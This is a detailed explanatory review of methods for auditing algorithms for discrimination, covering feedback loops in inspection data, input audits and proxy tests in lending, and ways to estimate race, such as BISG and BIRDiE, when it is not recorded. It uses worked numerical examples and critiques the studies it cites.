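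To detect skewed delivery, an advertiser has to compare the people who saw an advertisement with the people who could have seen it. Counting views can hide a skew. Imana and colleagues note that an advertisement shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would look balanced under Meta's settlement. Lambrecht and Tucker's data show a milder version of this problem, because the women who saw the careers advertisement saw it more often than the men did, so the gap in people reached was larger than the gap in views. To find the cause of a skew, researchers run pairs of advertisements that differ in only one respect, such as the picture, the budget or the goal.

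### Checks that produce their own evidence

Decisions based on scores also affect the data for the next model. Suppose 10 percent of people in each of two neighbourhoods misuse a benefit. An agency that makes 100 checks a year starts with 60 in the first neighbourhood and 40 in the second, and finds 6 and 4 cases. If it divides next year's checks in proportion to the recorded cases, it will again make 60 checks in the first and 40 in the second. Dividing the checks this way can never correct the original imbalance, although misuse is equally common in both neighbourhoods.

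If the agency instead moves 10 more checks each year to the neighbourhood where it found more cases, the imbalance grows. It finds 7 and 3 cases in the second year, 8 and 2 in the third, and by the fifth year it finds all 10 in the first neighbourhood. A model trained on these records would predict them accurately, and its predictions would seem to justify sending every inspector there. DUO's records of misuse and police records of arrests have the same weakness.

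In credit, missing records keep the loop going. Someone who can't get a loan builds no repayment history, so their file stays thin, their next score is noisy and the next lender may refuse them too. Blattner and Nelson call this persistence "credit score hysteresis" and describe the mechanism, but they do not measure how long its effects last. A researcher could do so by following applicants who scored just above and just below a lender's cut-off. The two groups start out almost the same, so if their files and scores diverge over the following years, the original decision is the likely cause.

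The simplest warning sign in data from checks is that one group has more recorded cases but not more cases per check. In the example, the agency finds more misuse in the first neighbourhood every year, but it always finds misuse among 10 percent of the people it checks in either neighbourhood. Real inspectors do not choose people at random within a neighbourhood, so a difference in this rate may only mean that they are better at choosing whom to check in one place than in the other. Checking some people chosen at random in both neighbourhoods avoids this problem and gives the next model some records that don't depend on the previous model's choices.

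## What does an audit of a model's inputs catch, and what does it miss?

An input audit reviews which features a model uses and how it uses them, without comparing results across groups. An organisation can do one before using the model to make decisions, and the simplest kind needs no data on protected attributes. American lenders have a lot of practice with these audits because federal law has banned discrimination in every kind of credit since the 1970s. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) describes what lenders do, based on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors.

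### Reading the list of features

Most lenders start by checking that a model's input features include no protected attribute and asking whether each feature has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness. A regulator told Black and colleagues that many institutions sort features into red, yellow and green lists. Models may not use red features, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible relationship to credit.

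This review would have caught the "non-Dutch nationality" criterion in the childcare benefits model. It can also catch a feature whose name reveals the protected attribute, such as attendance at a women's college, if the reviewer recognises the name. But it depends on intuition, and DUO's developers also found their criteria intuitive. Distance and type of education sound relevant to whether a student really lives away from home, so a reviewer would probably have put both on the green list.

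Lenders rate their models by risk. Models that approve loans or set prices get both a review of their inputs and a comparison of results across groups. Models that affect customers less directly get a less thorough check, and for some of them the review of inputs may be most of the audit.

### Screening features one at a time

Many lenders then calculate how strongly each feature correlates with a protected attribute, and either look more closely at the most strongly correlated features or remove them. This requires data on the attribute, or at least estimates of it.

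A correlation is an average over everyone in the data, so it can be low even when one value reveals a few people's group almost with certainty. Suppose 20 percent of applicants belong to a group, and 1 percent of applicants list a certain language school. If 92 percent of those who list the school belong to the group, the correlation between the two is only 0.18, which few reviewers would worry about. But a flexible model can treat the applicants who list the school differently from everyone else.

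Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposed a test for this problem in November. It measures a feature's "proxy capacity", meaning how well someone could reconstruct the protected attribute from that feature, by looking for the feature's most revealing value. Let Z be 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. For a feature with categories, the analyst calculates the share of group members in each category. For a numerical feature, the analyst first divides the values into regions, for example ten with equal numbers of people. The feature fails if the highest share reaches a threshold T:

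max P(Z = 1 | X in R) ≥ T, where the maximum is over all regions R of the feature X.

Using the same T for every group, such as 95 percent, would rarely detect a proxy for a small minority, because smaller groups need stronger evidence to reach it. As in the supermarket example, the evidence multiplies the odds of membership. Its strength, B, is the share of members whose values fall in the region, divided by the same share for non-members. A probability of 95 percent means odds of 19 to 1. If the group makes up half the population, the odds start at 1 and B has to be 19. If it makes up 3 percent, the odds start at 0.03 / 0.97, or about 0.031, and B has to be about 614.

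Sharma instead requires the same B for every group and calculates the threshold from the group's share of the population, π:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

| Group's share of the population | Evidence needed to reach 95% | Threshold if B is 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 614 | 37% |
| 20% | 76 | 83% |
| 50% | 19 | 95% |
| 80% | 4.75 | 99% |

In simulations with 10,000 records and a group that made up 20 percent of them, Sharma compared this test with five measures of average association. The table shows two of these measures for three features with the same underlying strength of association. All three exceed the threshold of 0.83.

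| How the feature reveals the group | Highest share of members | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The share rises steadily with the feature | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| The share jumps within one range of values | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| One rare value reveals membership | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Cramér's V, which measures association in a table of counts, was 0.57 for the second pattern, compared with 0.74 for the first. Sharma's conclusion that average measures struggle with the second and third patterns is therefore too strong for Cramér's V on the second pattern. But all five measures were low for the rare value.

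The new test also shows which value of an input is revealing. In a widely used dataset on American incomes, it identifies "husband" as a proxy for being male and "wife" as a proxy for being female. Mutual information, another average measure, scored birth in the United States higher than birth in China, India or Vietnam as an indicator of Asian or Pacific Islander race. American birth makes that race less likely, and its total score is high because it applies to so many people.

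The result depends heavily on B, which the analyst chooses. Sharma uses 19 in the simulations but 3 for Californian census data, where the test flags education as a proxy for "some other race". About 29 percent of people without a high-school diploma belong to that category, compared with 12 percent of everyone. With B set to 19, that share would have to exceed 72 percent for the test to flag education. Based on DUO's figures for students with a non-European background, B is about 6 for the two lowest vocational levels, so type of education would fail at 3 and pass at 19. For living within a kilometre of one's parents, B is about 2.6, which would pass at both.

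Sharma suggests choosing B by looking at features that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores. This would make decisions more consistent, but it would also build in whatever lenders tolerate today.

The result also depends on the size of the regions. Large regions can dilute a small pocket of group members, while very small ones contain pockets by chance. Because the test takes the highest share, chance pushes the result up, so Sharma recommends using the lower end of a confidence interval.

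Lenders that estimate race need a further correction. Suppose an estimate gives every member of a group a 0.9 probability of belonging to it, and everyone else 0.1. A region that is 95 percent members will appear to be 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86 percent, so the lender has to lower the threshold. This correction fails if the estimate uses the feature under test, so a lender that infers race partly from addresses can't use those estimates to test postcodes.

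The test's biggest limitation is that it examines one feature at a time. The season and method of application in the earlier example would both pass, although together they reveal membership with certainty. Ten traits like the choice of supermarket, each with a B of only 1.5, would also pass. An analyst could test combinations instead, but 100 features make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three.

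The test also doesn't check whether the model uses the feature or whether anyone is worse off as a result. The result of a sickle cell gene test would fail as a feature, even when a doctor has good reason to use it. Sharma deliberately leaves out the target so that a feature gets the same rating in every model. The lending platform Upstart employs Sharma, funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods, which include a way of adjusting features that fail. The experiments used only simulated and public data, so we don't yet know how well the test works in real lending.

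### Reading the model's explanations

An auditor who has the finished model can compute feature importances, which rank features by how much the predictions depend on them. In the biased-managers example with a single trait, the school would come first, and the auditor might ask why. With twenty traits, each would account for only about 0.6 percent of the variance in the predictions, so none would stand out. In the hospital example, past spending would come first but look legitimate.

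One kind of explanation for a single decision is a minimal set of facts about the person that guarantees the decision, whatever the other facts are. Under a definition from earlier research, a decision is biased if changing only the person's protected attribute would change it. A decision is biased in this sense exactly when every such explanation includes the protected attribute.

Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, prove that a model can pass this test and still discriminate by proxy. Their example uses a German credit dataset that contains no single women borrowing to buy a car. Suppose one lender approves single men who want a car, and another approves single people who want a car. The two lenders make the same decision about everyone in the data. Only the first lender's decisions are biased under the definition, because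 changing a man's sex to female would turn his approval into a refusal, while the second lender's rule doesn't mention sex. By their theorem, someone can construct such a pair of models whenever known facts about the population make a feature a proxy.

Sonna and Grastien therefore also count an explanation as biased if it doesn't mention the attribute but all the real people it fits share the same value of it. In their example, an applicant called Yahya is approved because of his age, savings, loan length, purpose and marital status. Only men fit that description, so the explanation counts as biased. They conclude that he was approved mainly because he is a man, but a description that happens to fit only men doesn't show that sex influenced the model. The absence of single women buying cars is probably a quirk of the dataset. The new definition is also too narrow, since an explanation that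 fits 99 men and one woman would pass.

Language models make explanations even harder to use, because their input is text with no fixed list of features. Sharma cites an experiment by Hofmann and colleagues (2024) in which language models assigned worse outcomes to speakers of African American English because of their dialect alone. Kondapally and colleagues (2026) later found that this bias grows when a model compares texts in different dialects side by side, as it would when ranking cover letters for a recruiter.

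The recruiter can also ask the model to justify its ranking, but the explanation is also generated text and may leave out factors that affected the ranking. A more reliable check is to submit the same letter in two dialects, with identical qualifications, and compare the results. This tests the effect of dialect directly.

### Searching inside the model

A more thorough audit looks for a calculation inside the model that both correlates with the protected attribute and affects the result. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, call this proxy use. To show why both conditions matter, they give the example of a bank that knows applicants' postcodes. Suppose it accepts people from one mostly White postcode and one mostly Black postcode, and rejects people from another mostly White postcode and another mostly Black one. The postcodes reveal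 race, but the bank doesn't use them to separate applicants by race. An audit that only screens inputs for correlation with race would still flag postcode.

In another of their examples, the bank hides what it is doing. It also records how interested applicants are in a loan, which is unrelated to race:

| | Very interested | Less interested |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly White postcodes | Accept | Reject |
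| Mostly Black postcodes | Reject | Accept |

If half of the applicants in each area are very interested in a loan, the bank accepts 50 percent of applicants from each area, and the adverse impact ratio is 1. But in the mostly Black postcodes, it rejects everyone who is very interested and makes offers only to people who are unlikely to take them. The search finds the step that sorts postcodes by race. To measure that step's influence, the auditor replaces its result for one applicant with its result for a randomly chosen applicant and sees how often the decision changes. If the two areas have the same number of applicants, the decision changes half the time.

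An outcome test could also have caught this bank by comparing only the very interested applicants, but the auditor would have to think of that comparison. The search doesn't require the auditor to guess which subgroup to examine. However, it needs access to the model's code and looks only at calculations that appear there, so its result can depend on how the program is written. It also doesn't determine whether a proxy is acceptable, which Datta and colleagues assume a human expert will decide.

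Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, adapted the idea to models that add up weighted features. A component P of such a model can include any fraction of each term:

P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with every α between 0 and 1,

where the Xs are the features and the βs are the model's weights. The component's association with the protected attribute is their squared correlation, and its influence is Var(P) divided by the variance of the model's predictions. If both exceed thresholds chosen by the auditor, the component is a proxy.

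This search can catch combinations that a screen of single features misses. In the example with twenty traits, suppose the auditor sets the thresholds at 0.5 for association and 0.05 for influence. Each trait has an association of 0.36 and an influence of about 0.006, so none qualifies on its own. All twenty together have an association of 0.92 and an influence of 1, so the search finds them. The search includes fractions of terms because part of one term plus all of another may track the group better than the two whole terms do.

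Trying every combination would take too long, so Yeom and colleagues turn the search into an optimisation problem. The fast version can prove that a model contains no proxy, but it sometimes raises false alarms. The auditor can also exempt a feature and look for proxies that don't rely on it, though someone has to decide whether the organisation's reason for using that feature is good enough. In one of two policing datasets, exempting a feature left only much weaker proxies, which suggests that a single feature can account for much of the proxy use in a model.

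### The case against input audits

In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis argues that regulators should stop relying on input audits for machine-learning models and test the results instead. Gillis simulated a lender using real mortgage applications from the Boston area, with more than 40 variables for each applicant. The data didn't include defaults, so Gillis simulated them from a model of which applications lenders had refused, adjusting the default rates to match published statistics. The lender trained a random forest on 2,000 applicants without using race, and Gillis applied it to 2,000 others.

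The loan variables predicted attributes that American lenders cannot legally use. They predicted whether an applicant was older than the local median with an AUC of 0.84, and marital status with an AUC of 0.90. Gillis writes that they also identified Black borrowers better than postcode areas did, but the printed figures suggest the opposite, with an AUC of 0.79 for the loan variables and 0.86 for the postcode areas. An AUC of 0.79 is still far better than guessing, which would score 0.5.

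Without race as an input, the model still predicted higher default risks for minority applicants than for White applicants. Gillis then removed the ten variables most correlated with race. The gap between the groups' median predictions narrowed but didn't disappear. Part of the narrowing occurred because a model with fewer variables makes less varied predictions for everyone.

This is good evidence that removing race and its closest correlates doesn't guarantee equal results, but weaker evidence that the model was using race. If one group has lower incomes and income predicts default, a gap would remain even in a model that couldn't infer race. Fuster and colleagues found that inferring race explained little of the improvement in their mortgage predictions. The simulated defaults also came from lenders' refusals, so any prejudice in those refusals would have affected the outcome the model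 was trained to predict. Gillis accepts that inferring an attribute matters less when the attribute only stands in for something the lender could measure directly, and more when it predicts default in its own right, as age might.

Leaving out race can even widen a gap between groups. Gillis shows this with an invented example in which discrimination keeps able minority students out of college. In a numerical version, the two groups are the same size, and half the people in each have high ability. People with high ability default 5 percent of the time and everyone else 15 percent, so both groups have a true default rate of 10 percent. In the majority, 80 percent of people with high ability and 20 percent of the others attended college. In the minority, the shares are 40 percent and 10 percent.

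A lender that sees only college attendance predicts a risk of 7 percent for applicants who attended and 11.8 percent for those who didn't. Its predictions average 9.4 percent for the majority and 10.6 percent for the minority, although the correct average for both groups is 10 percent. If the lender also uses race, it predicts 13 percent for majority applicants who didn't attend and 11 percent for minority applicants who didn't, and both groups' averages are correct. A check that race is absent from the inputs would pass the first set of predictions and fail the second. Gillis claims only that nobody can tell in advance whether including race will narrow or widen the gap.

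Some proposals would allow only features from an approved list. In Gillis's simulation, a model restricted to a few traditional variables was less accurate. Such a list could also exclude people whom traditional credit data don't cover. In 2010, 11 percent of American adults had no credit record, and another 8.3 percent had too little recent history for a score.

### The Input Accountability Test

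Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, defend auditing a model's inputs rather than its outcomes. They argue that rules about outcomes can permit illegitimate discrimination or require corrections that courts are unlikely to accept. Yeom and colleagues give an example of the first problem. A police force with a racially biased risk model can equalise the groups' average scores by arbitrarily lowering the scores of some people in the disadvantaged group, but the model still treats the rest of that group unfairly.

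Bartlett and colleagues propose testing each feature before the model may use it. As Gillis describes the test, the analyst

1. chooses a legitimate target, such as creditworthiness,
2. splits the feature into a part that the target explains and a remainder,
3. checks whether the remainder correlates with a protected attribute, and
4. drops the feature if it does.

The test works best when an employer or lender can measure what it cares about but uses a rough substitute. Suppose a warehouse needs strong workers and selects them by height. Among equally strong people, men are taller than women on average, so the part of height that strength doesn't explain correlates with sex, and height fails the test. A direct measure of strength passes, even if more men than women score well on it. The test is meant to protect people who have the quality the employer needs but lack the feature it selects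 for.

This is a better question than whether a feature correlates with the group. In the hospital example, a correlation screen might not flag past spending. With need as the target, past spending clearly fails this test, because patients in group B spend less than equally ill patients in group A. But if the hospital chooses next year's spending as the target, past spending explains it perfectly and leaves no remainder, so the feature passes. The feature that causes the discrimination can therefore pass the test if the target is biased.

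The test can also reject too many inputs when it uses the targets lenders usually have, such as whether a loan was repaid. Suppose 70 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B have high incomes. In both groups, people with high incomes default 4 percent of the time and people with low incomes 12 percent. Among those who repaid, 72 percent of group A and 42 percent of group B have high incomes. Income still correlates with group membership after accounting for repayment, so it fails the test, although it is the only thing that affects default in this example. This happens because whether a person repaid one loan is weak evidence of how creditworthy they are. Income might pass if the test used creditworthiness itself, but lenders can't observe that.

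Gillis makes the same objection. She argues that even traditional credit features would probably fail an input audit, and that lenders might have to stop setting individual prices. Bartlett and colleagues had earlier proposed allowing features that fit an economic model of repayment, including debt, income, wealth and living costs. Gillis replies that nobody knows the true model, and that leaving out a factor that matters more for minority borrowers could increase the bias.

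Gillis has the stronger case on whether an input audit can establish that a model is fair, since the college example alone shows that it can't. Input audits can still reveal a bad feature before it harms anyone, and the search for internal calculations can help explain a disparity that an outcome test has found. The Input Accountability Test is most useful for features that replace something the organisation could measure directly, and least useful for outcomes that depend partly on luck, such as loan defaults.

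### Which audits catch which problems

These methods miss what people, such as DUO's caseworkers, do with the scores. They also reveal little about whether one group has too few examples or noisier records than another. The table is for an auditor who has the data and access each method needs.

| How the group loses out | Reading the feature list | Screening single features | Reading explanations | Searching inside the model | Input Accountability Test |
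|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses the attribute itself | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes, if it has enough influence | Yes |
| One feature stands in for it | Only if its name gives it away | Usually | Only if the reader recognises it | Yes, if it has enough influence | Yes, if it differs between people with the same target value |
| Several features stand in for it together | No | Only if one also fails alone | Rarely | Often | Only if one also fails alone |
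| The target is biased | No | Sometimes | Rarely | Only if part of the model closely tracks the group | Only if the test uses a better target |
| The data are scarce or noisy for one group | No | No | Rarely | No | Rarely |
| People use the scores unequally | No | No | No | No | No |

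## How can disparities be measured when the attribute is not recorded?

An outcome test compares decisions or errors across groups, so whoever runs one has to know who belongs to each group. An organisation that avoided collecting protected attributes can ask people which groups they belong to, get someone else to link its records to data on the attribute, estimate the attribute, or search for badly treated people without using groups.

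### Asking people or a statistics office

People's own answers are usually the best evidence of their ethnicity, but not everyone answers. The lender that approves 60 percent of one group and 42 percent of another has an adverse impact ratio of 0.70. Suppose it asks about ethnicity after its decision, and 80 percent of approved applicants reply but 40 percent of rejected ones do. Among those who reply, the approval rates are 75 and 59 percent, and the ratio rises to 0.79. Asking before the decision avoids this error because applicants don't yet know the result.

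A statistics office may already hold data on the missing attribute. Statistics Netherlands had data on where DUO's students and their parents were born, but it gave researchers only totals. Holstege and colleagues explain that it rounded each count to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people. Researchers could use the totals to compare students by education, age and distance from their parents, but could not learn any individual's origin. This protection also means that researchers must request new totals to check a new combination of facts.

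Private companies in the Netherlands cannot request such totals. A trusted third party could do the linking for them. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) traces this approach to British government work on access to demographic data. The third party could also provide a model instead of totals. *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an organisation with data on the attribute train a model to estimate it from other features. Other organisations would then use the estimates to make their own models fairer. The estimates can be wrong about many individuals as long as, for any plausible decision model, they are right on average among the people that model would misjudge.

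### Searching for badly treated clusters

Some methods need no information about groups. Holstege and colleagues applied one of them, hierarchical bias-aware clustering, to DUO's data. The analyst chooses what counts as bad treatment, in this case a high-risk rating. The software then

1. puts everyone in one cluster,
2. picks the cluster in which the ratings vary most,
3. splits it in two, keeping people with similar features together,
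4. keeps the split if both parts are large enough and at least one has as high a share of high-risk ratings as the original, and
5. repeats steps 2 to 4 with clusters it hasn't yet tried to split.

The condition about ratings in step 4 is always true, because the two parts of a cluster cannot both be below its average. The minimum size therefore does most to determine how many clusters the software finds. For 2014 it found three, after the researchers left out 34,050 students whose risk DUO couldn't compute:

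| Typical students | Number | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, often far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Vocational students, often close to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The last column comes from Statistics Netherlands' totals rather than the clustering. Without it, an analyst would have learned only that vocational students who lived near their parents often got high-risk ratings, which was already clear from DUO's rule. This is an easy test for the method because the software clustered students by the same three features that determined their ratings. The method could be more useful for analysing a model too complex to read, or decisions like those of DUO's caseworkers.

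Clusters are also a poor measure of the size of a disparity. Combining the numbers in the table suggests that DUO rated about 28 percent of students with a non-European background as high risk, compared with 18 percent of other students. That is a ratio of 1.5, but the true ratio among all recipients was 2.0. Each cluster contains students from both groups, so its average hides the differences between them.

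The search can also find disparities that don't exist. Holstege and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with five clusters that fared equally well on average. The software still found clusters that seemed to fare worse, because it chose them using the same data that the researchers then used to measure the differences. The apparent differences disappeared in data that the software hadn't seen. For the DUO audit, the researchers therefore set aside 20 percent of students to test the clusters.

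Testing several clusters also makes false alarms more likely. If each of five independent tests has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 23 percent. The researchers used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent among the tests. This kept false alarms to the expected rate, but made the method more likely to miss real differences.

A model's predictions need a further check because even a model trained on pure noise will predict different results for people with different features, so some clusters will appear to fare worse. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the outcomes many times and checked whether the real clusters differed by more than clusters in the shuffled data. Whether this is the right standard depends on the purpose of the audit, since people who get low scores from a model trained on noise still have those scores, and have more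 reason to complain because the scores are baseless.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

To measure a disparity by race, an analyst needs at least an estimate of each person's race. The usual American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed and financial regulators later adopted. It combines census data on surnames with census data on where people live. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is

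P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′),

where the sum covers all groups r′.

Suppose there are two groups, and 40 percent of people with a certain surname belong to the first and 60 percent to the second. The person lives in an area that is home to 0.2 percent of all members of the first group and 0.05 percent of all members of the second. The calculation is

- first group: 0.40 × 0.002 = 0.0008,
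- second group: 0.60 × 0.0005 = 0.0003,
- probability of the first group: 0.0008 / 0.0011 = 73 percent.

The address multiplies the odds by four, in the same way as the supermarket in the earlier example. P(g | r) is the share of the group that lives in the area, not the group's share of the area's residents. Using the latter would count the groups' overall sizes twice, because the surname data already reflect them.

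BISG assumes that surname and address are independent within each group, which isn't quite true because relatives who share a surname often live near each other. Broad categories also make the assumption less accurate. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, point out that the American census puts people of Chinese, Indian and Filipino origin in one Asian group, although these populations have different surnames and tend to live in different places.

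North Carolina's voter register lists names, addresses and self-reported race, so researchers can use it to check the estimates. Xin and colleagues used a version of BISG that also considers first names, and assigned each of 1.85 million voters to their most likely group. By their counts, the assigned group was correct for 91 percent of White voters, 79 percent of Hispanic voters, 65 percent of Black voters and 57 percent of Asian voters. The paper gives a higher figure for Black voters, 73.9 percent, which is the share of voters labelled Black who reported being Black. The method labelled 140,072 Black voters as White.

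### From probabilities to a disparity

An analyst can use these probabilities to compare groups by setting a threshold and treating everyone above it as a member of the group. Another way is to use the probabilities as weights, so that someone with a 70 percent chance of belonging to group A counts as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows that using a threshold to assign people to groups can greatly exaggerate a disparity. In its example, a rich neighbourhood has 70 residents from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70 percent for A and 30 percent for B, a gap of 40 points. An analyst who infers group from address alone, with a threshold of 50 percent, labels everyone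 in the rich neighbourhood A and everyone in the poor one B, and so estimates a gap of 100 points.

Weighting gives the right answer here, but not in every case. The table adds two other policies, the first also from Chen and colleagues. Under both, the lender treats neighbours from the two groups differently. All gaps are in percentage points.

| Policy | True gap | Gap with a threshold | Gap with weights |
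|---|---|---|---|
| Approves the rich neighbourhood only | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Approves 70% of A and 80% of B in the rich neighbourhood, 20% and 30% in the poor one | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Approves 80% of A and 70% of B in the rich neighbourhood, 30% and 20% in the poor one | 30 | 54 | 22 |

In a large sample, the weighted estimate of a group's approval rate differs from the true rate by

−E[Cov(1(A = u), Y | Z)] / P(A = u),

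where u is the group, Y is 1 for an approval, and Z is the information behind the probabilities, such as name and address. The covariance measures whether members of the group do better or worse than other people with the same Z. In the last row of the table it is −0.021 for group B, which makes up half the population, so weighting puts B's approval rate 4.2 points too high.

Weighting understates the gap if a lender treats members of a group worse than neighbours with the same surname, which is a serious weakness in an audit for discrimination. Thresholds usually overstate the gap. They generally did so when Chen and colleagues estimated race from location in real mortgage data, and the size of the error depended heavily on the threshold.

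The errors matter because regulators have relied on these estimates. BISG estimates supported a $98 million penalty against a large car-loan company. The case was controversial partly because later studies found that the method seemed to overstate disparities. Those findings make the size of the gap uncertain, but they don't show that the company treated borrowers equally.

### A correction that uses surnames

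Weighting is accurate if race makes no difference to the outcome among people with the same surname, address and other recorded traits. McCartan and colleagues developed a correction, BIRDiE, which instead assumes that surname makes no difference to the outcome among people with the same race, address and other traits.

Two surnames in one neighbourhood are enough to show how this helps. Suppose 80 percent of people with the first surname and 20 percent of people with the second belong to group B, and everyone else belongs to A. The lender approves 50 percent of people with the first surname and 68 percent of those with the second. If a and b are the two groups' approval rates and don't depend on surname, then

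0.8b + 0.2a = 50 and 0.2b + 0.8a = 68.

The solution is a = 74 and b = 44, a gap of 30 points. If the surnames are equally common, weighting gives a gap of only 11 points. Real data contain thousands of surnames, and BIRDiE uses all of them to find the rates that fit best.

McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on North Carolina's voter register by comparing the shares of Black and White voters who were registered Democrats. The true gap was 54.6 percentage points. The estimate was 24.1 points with the most popular BISG method and 48.5 with BIRDiE, an error about 80 percent smaller. They then applied BIRDiE to federal tax records, which don't include race, and found that far fewer Black and Hispanic taxpayers than White and Asian ones claimed the mortgage interest deduction. Differences in home ownership alone could not explain this.

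The correction can make the estimate less accurate if the decision-maker reacts to surnames. Suppose the lender approves 68 percent of people with the second surname but only 58 percent of people with the first, whatever their group. The true gap between the groups is 6 points, because more members of B have the first surname. Weighting estimates this gap correctly, but the equations give 17 points. An auditor of written job applications, where recruiters see a name but not a face, should therefore be cautious about using BIRDiE.

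Without either assumption, the analyst may be able to give only a range for the disparity. In the last row of the table above, the lender approves 77 people in the rich neighbourhood and 23 in the poor one. If the analyst knows only these totals and the racial mix, group A could have received anywhere from 47 to 93 of the 100 approvals, so the gap could be from 86 points in A's favour to 6 points in B's. More detailed data and further assumptions can narrow the range. The researchers who studied American tax audits reported a range for this reason.

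### Estimated race in regression audits

Regulators and companies often use regression to compare groups after adjusting for factors such as age. Xin and colleagues studied what happens when estimated race replaces real race in such a regression. Everyone labelled Black goes into one category, including the White people whom the method mislabelled. Apart from random variation, the coefficient for category j is then a weighted average of the true effects:

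estimated effect of j = Σ (number of people from group k labelled j × true effect of k) / number of people labelled j.

To test this, they matched the North Carolina voters to average car insurance premiums for their postcode, age and sex. The premiums were for a standard driver with a clean record. The table shows how much more each group paid than White voters, in dollars a month and without adjustment.

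| Group | Self-reported race | Effect of mixing alone | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |

The middle column shows what the gaps would be if mislabelled people paid the average premium for their true group. All three gaps shrink, because many of the people wrongly given a minority label are White and White voters had the lowest premiums. If this were the only problem, using estimated race would understate all three gaps.

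But the method tends to assign people to the majority group in their area, so it labels some White residents of mostly Black postcodes as Black. Premiums there were higher, so these residents paid more than the average White voter. This more than offset the effect of mixing groups, and the estimated gap for Black voters was 29 percent too large. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and the postcode's income, poverty and unemployment, the estimate was still too large, at 2.27 dollars instead of 1.74. The same kind of error can make a gap appear when no true gap remains after such adjustments.

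The paper's emphasis on shrinking gaps is odd, since the gap in the best-known comparison, between Black and White people, widened. The data probably exaggerate that widening. Everyone of the same age and sex in a postcode had the same premium, so location affected both the premiums and the estimates of race. Shrinkage may be the larger effect for decisions that depend more on people's own records. An auditor who can obtain self-reported race for even a modest random sample could check whether the estimates shrink or widen the gap.

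### Why it is harder to compare people of equal risk

All these methods work best for raw rates, such as the share of each group that gets a loan. A lender with unequal approval rates will usually reply that the groups differ in creditworthiness. To test this, an auditor has to compare people who are equally likely to repay, which requires information about their creditworthiness as well as their race.

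One difficulty is choosing which variables to adjust for. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) note in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* that modern lending models can use thousands of variables, and that leaving some out of the analysis can make discrimination look larger or smaller than it is. Adjusting for all of them in a regression doesn't help either, because if the model doesn't use race, its inputs fully explain its decisions, and the estimated effect of race will be zero even if the model is unfair.

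Comparing default rates among approved borrowers can mislead even when the lender's predictions are perfect. Suppose the lender approves everyone whose risk of default is at most 10 percent. Half of the approved borrowers in group A have a risk of 2 percent and half have a risk of 8 percent. In group B, 20 percent have a risk of 2 percent and 80 percent have a risk of 8 percent. The default rate is then 5.0 percent in group A and 6.8 percent in group B, although the lender applied the same standard to everyone. Economists call this problem inframarginality, because the averages include people far from the cut-off.

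Coots and colleagues compared profits instead. If interest rates correctly reflect risk, loans to every group should earn about the same return. Higher returns from one group suggest the lender charged that group too much. They examined 79,251 loans that an American online platform made in 2019, inferring race with BISG and sex from first names. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7 percent a year, compared with 8.3 to 8.8 percent for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women earned 9.1 percent and loans to men 8.3 percent.

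The platform therefore seems to have overcharged women and undercharged Black borrowers relative to their risk. It sought higher returns on riskier loans, but this doesn't explain the pattern, since it had set some of its highest target returns for Black borrowers and men. The researchers couldn't see the platform's own risk scores, so they trained a similar model on the same features. Their model overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. The test covers only the price of loans that the platform made. If the platform had turned away creditworthy Black applicants at random, no one could have detected this from the profits.

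Estimated race is also less reliable for comparing error rates than for comparing raw rates. Diana and colleagues prove that an ideal estimate of the attribute, based on all the features the model uses, always gives correct raw rates. People with the same features get the same decision, so it doesn't matter which of them belong to which group. For error rates, their proof requires the attribute and the outcome to be independent among people with the same features.

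Suppose a lender approves 100 borrowers with identical features, 50 in group A and 50 in group B, and 2 members of group A and 8 members of group B default. The best possible estimate of group membership from those features gives each borrower a 50 percent chance of belonging to either group, so it divides the 10 defaults equally. The analyst concludes that 10 percent of each group defaulted, but the true rates are 4 percent for group A and 16 percent for group B.

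### When an organisation may hold the data

The platform had to estimate its borrowers' race because American law generally bars lenders from collecting it. The main exception is mortgages, for which the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to record applicants' race and ethnicity. Chen and colleagues describe a narrower exception in the credit regulations, which lets lenders ask applicants to volunteer this information if the lenders use it only to check their own compliance. Insurance regulators have started to accept estimates too. According to Xin and colleagues, Colorado's draft testing rules and a New York circular both allow for the possibility that insurers will infer protected attributes.

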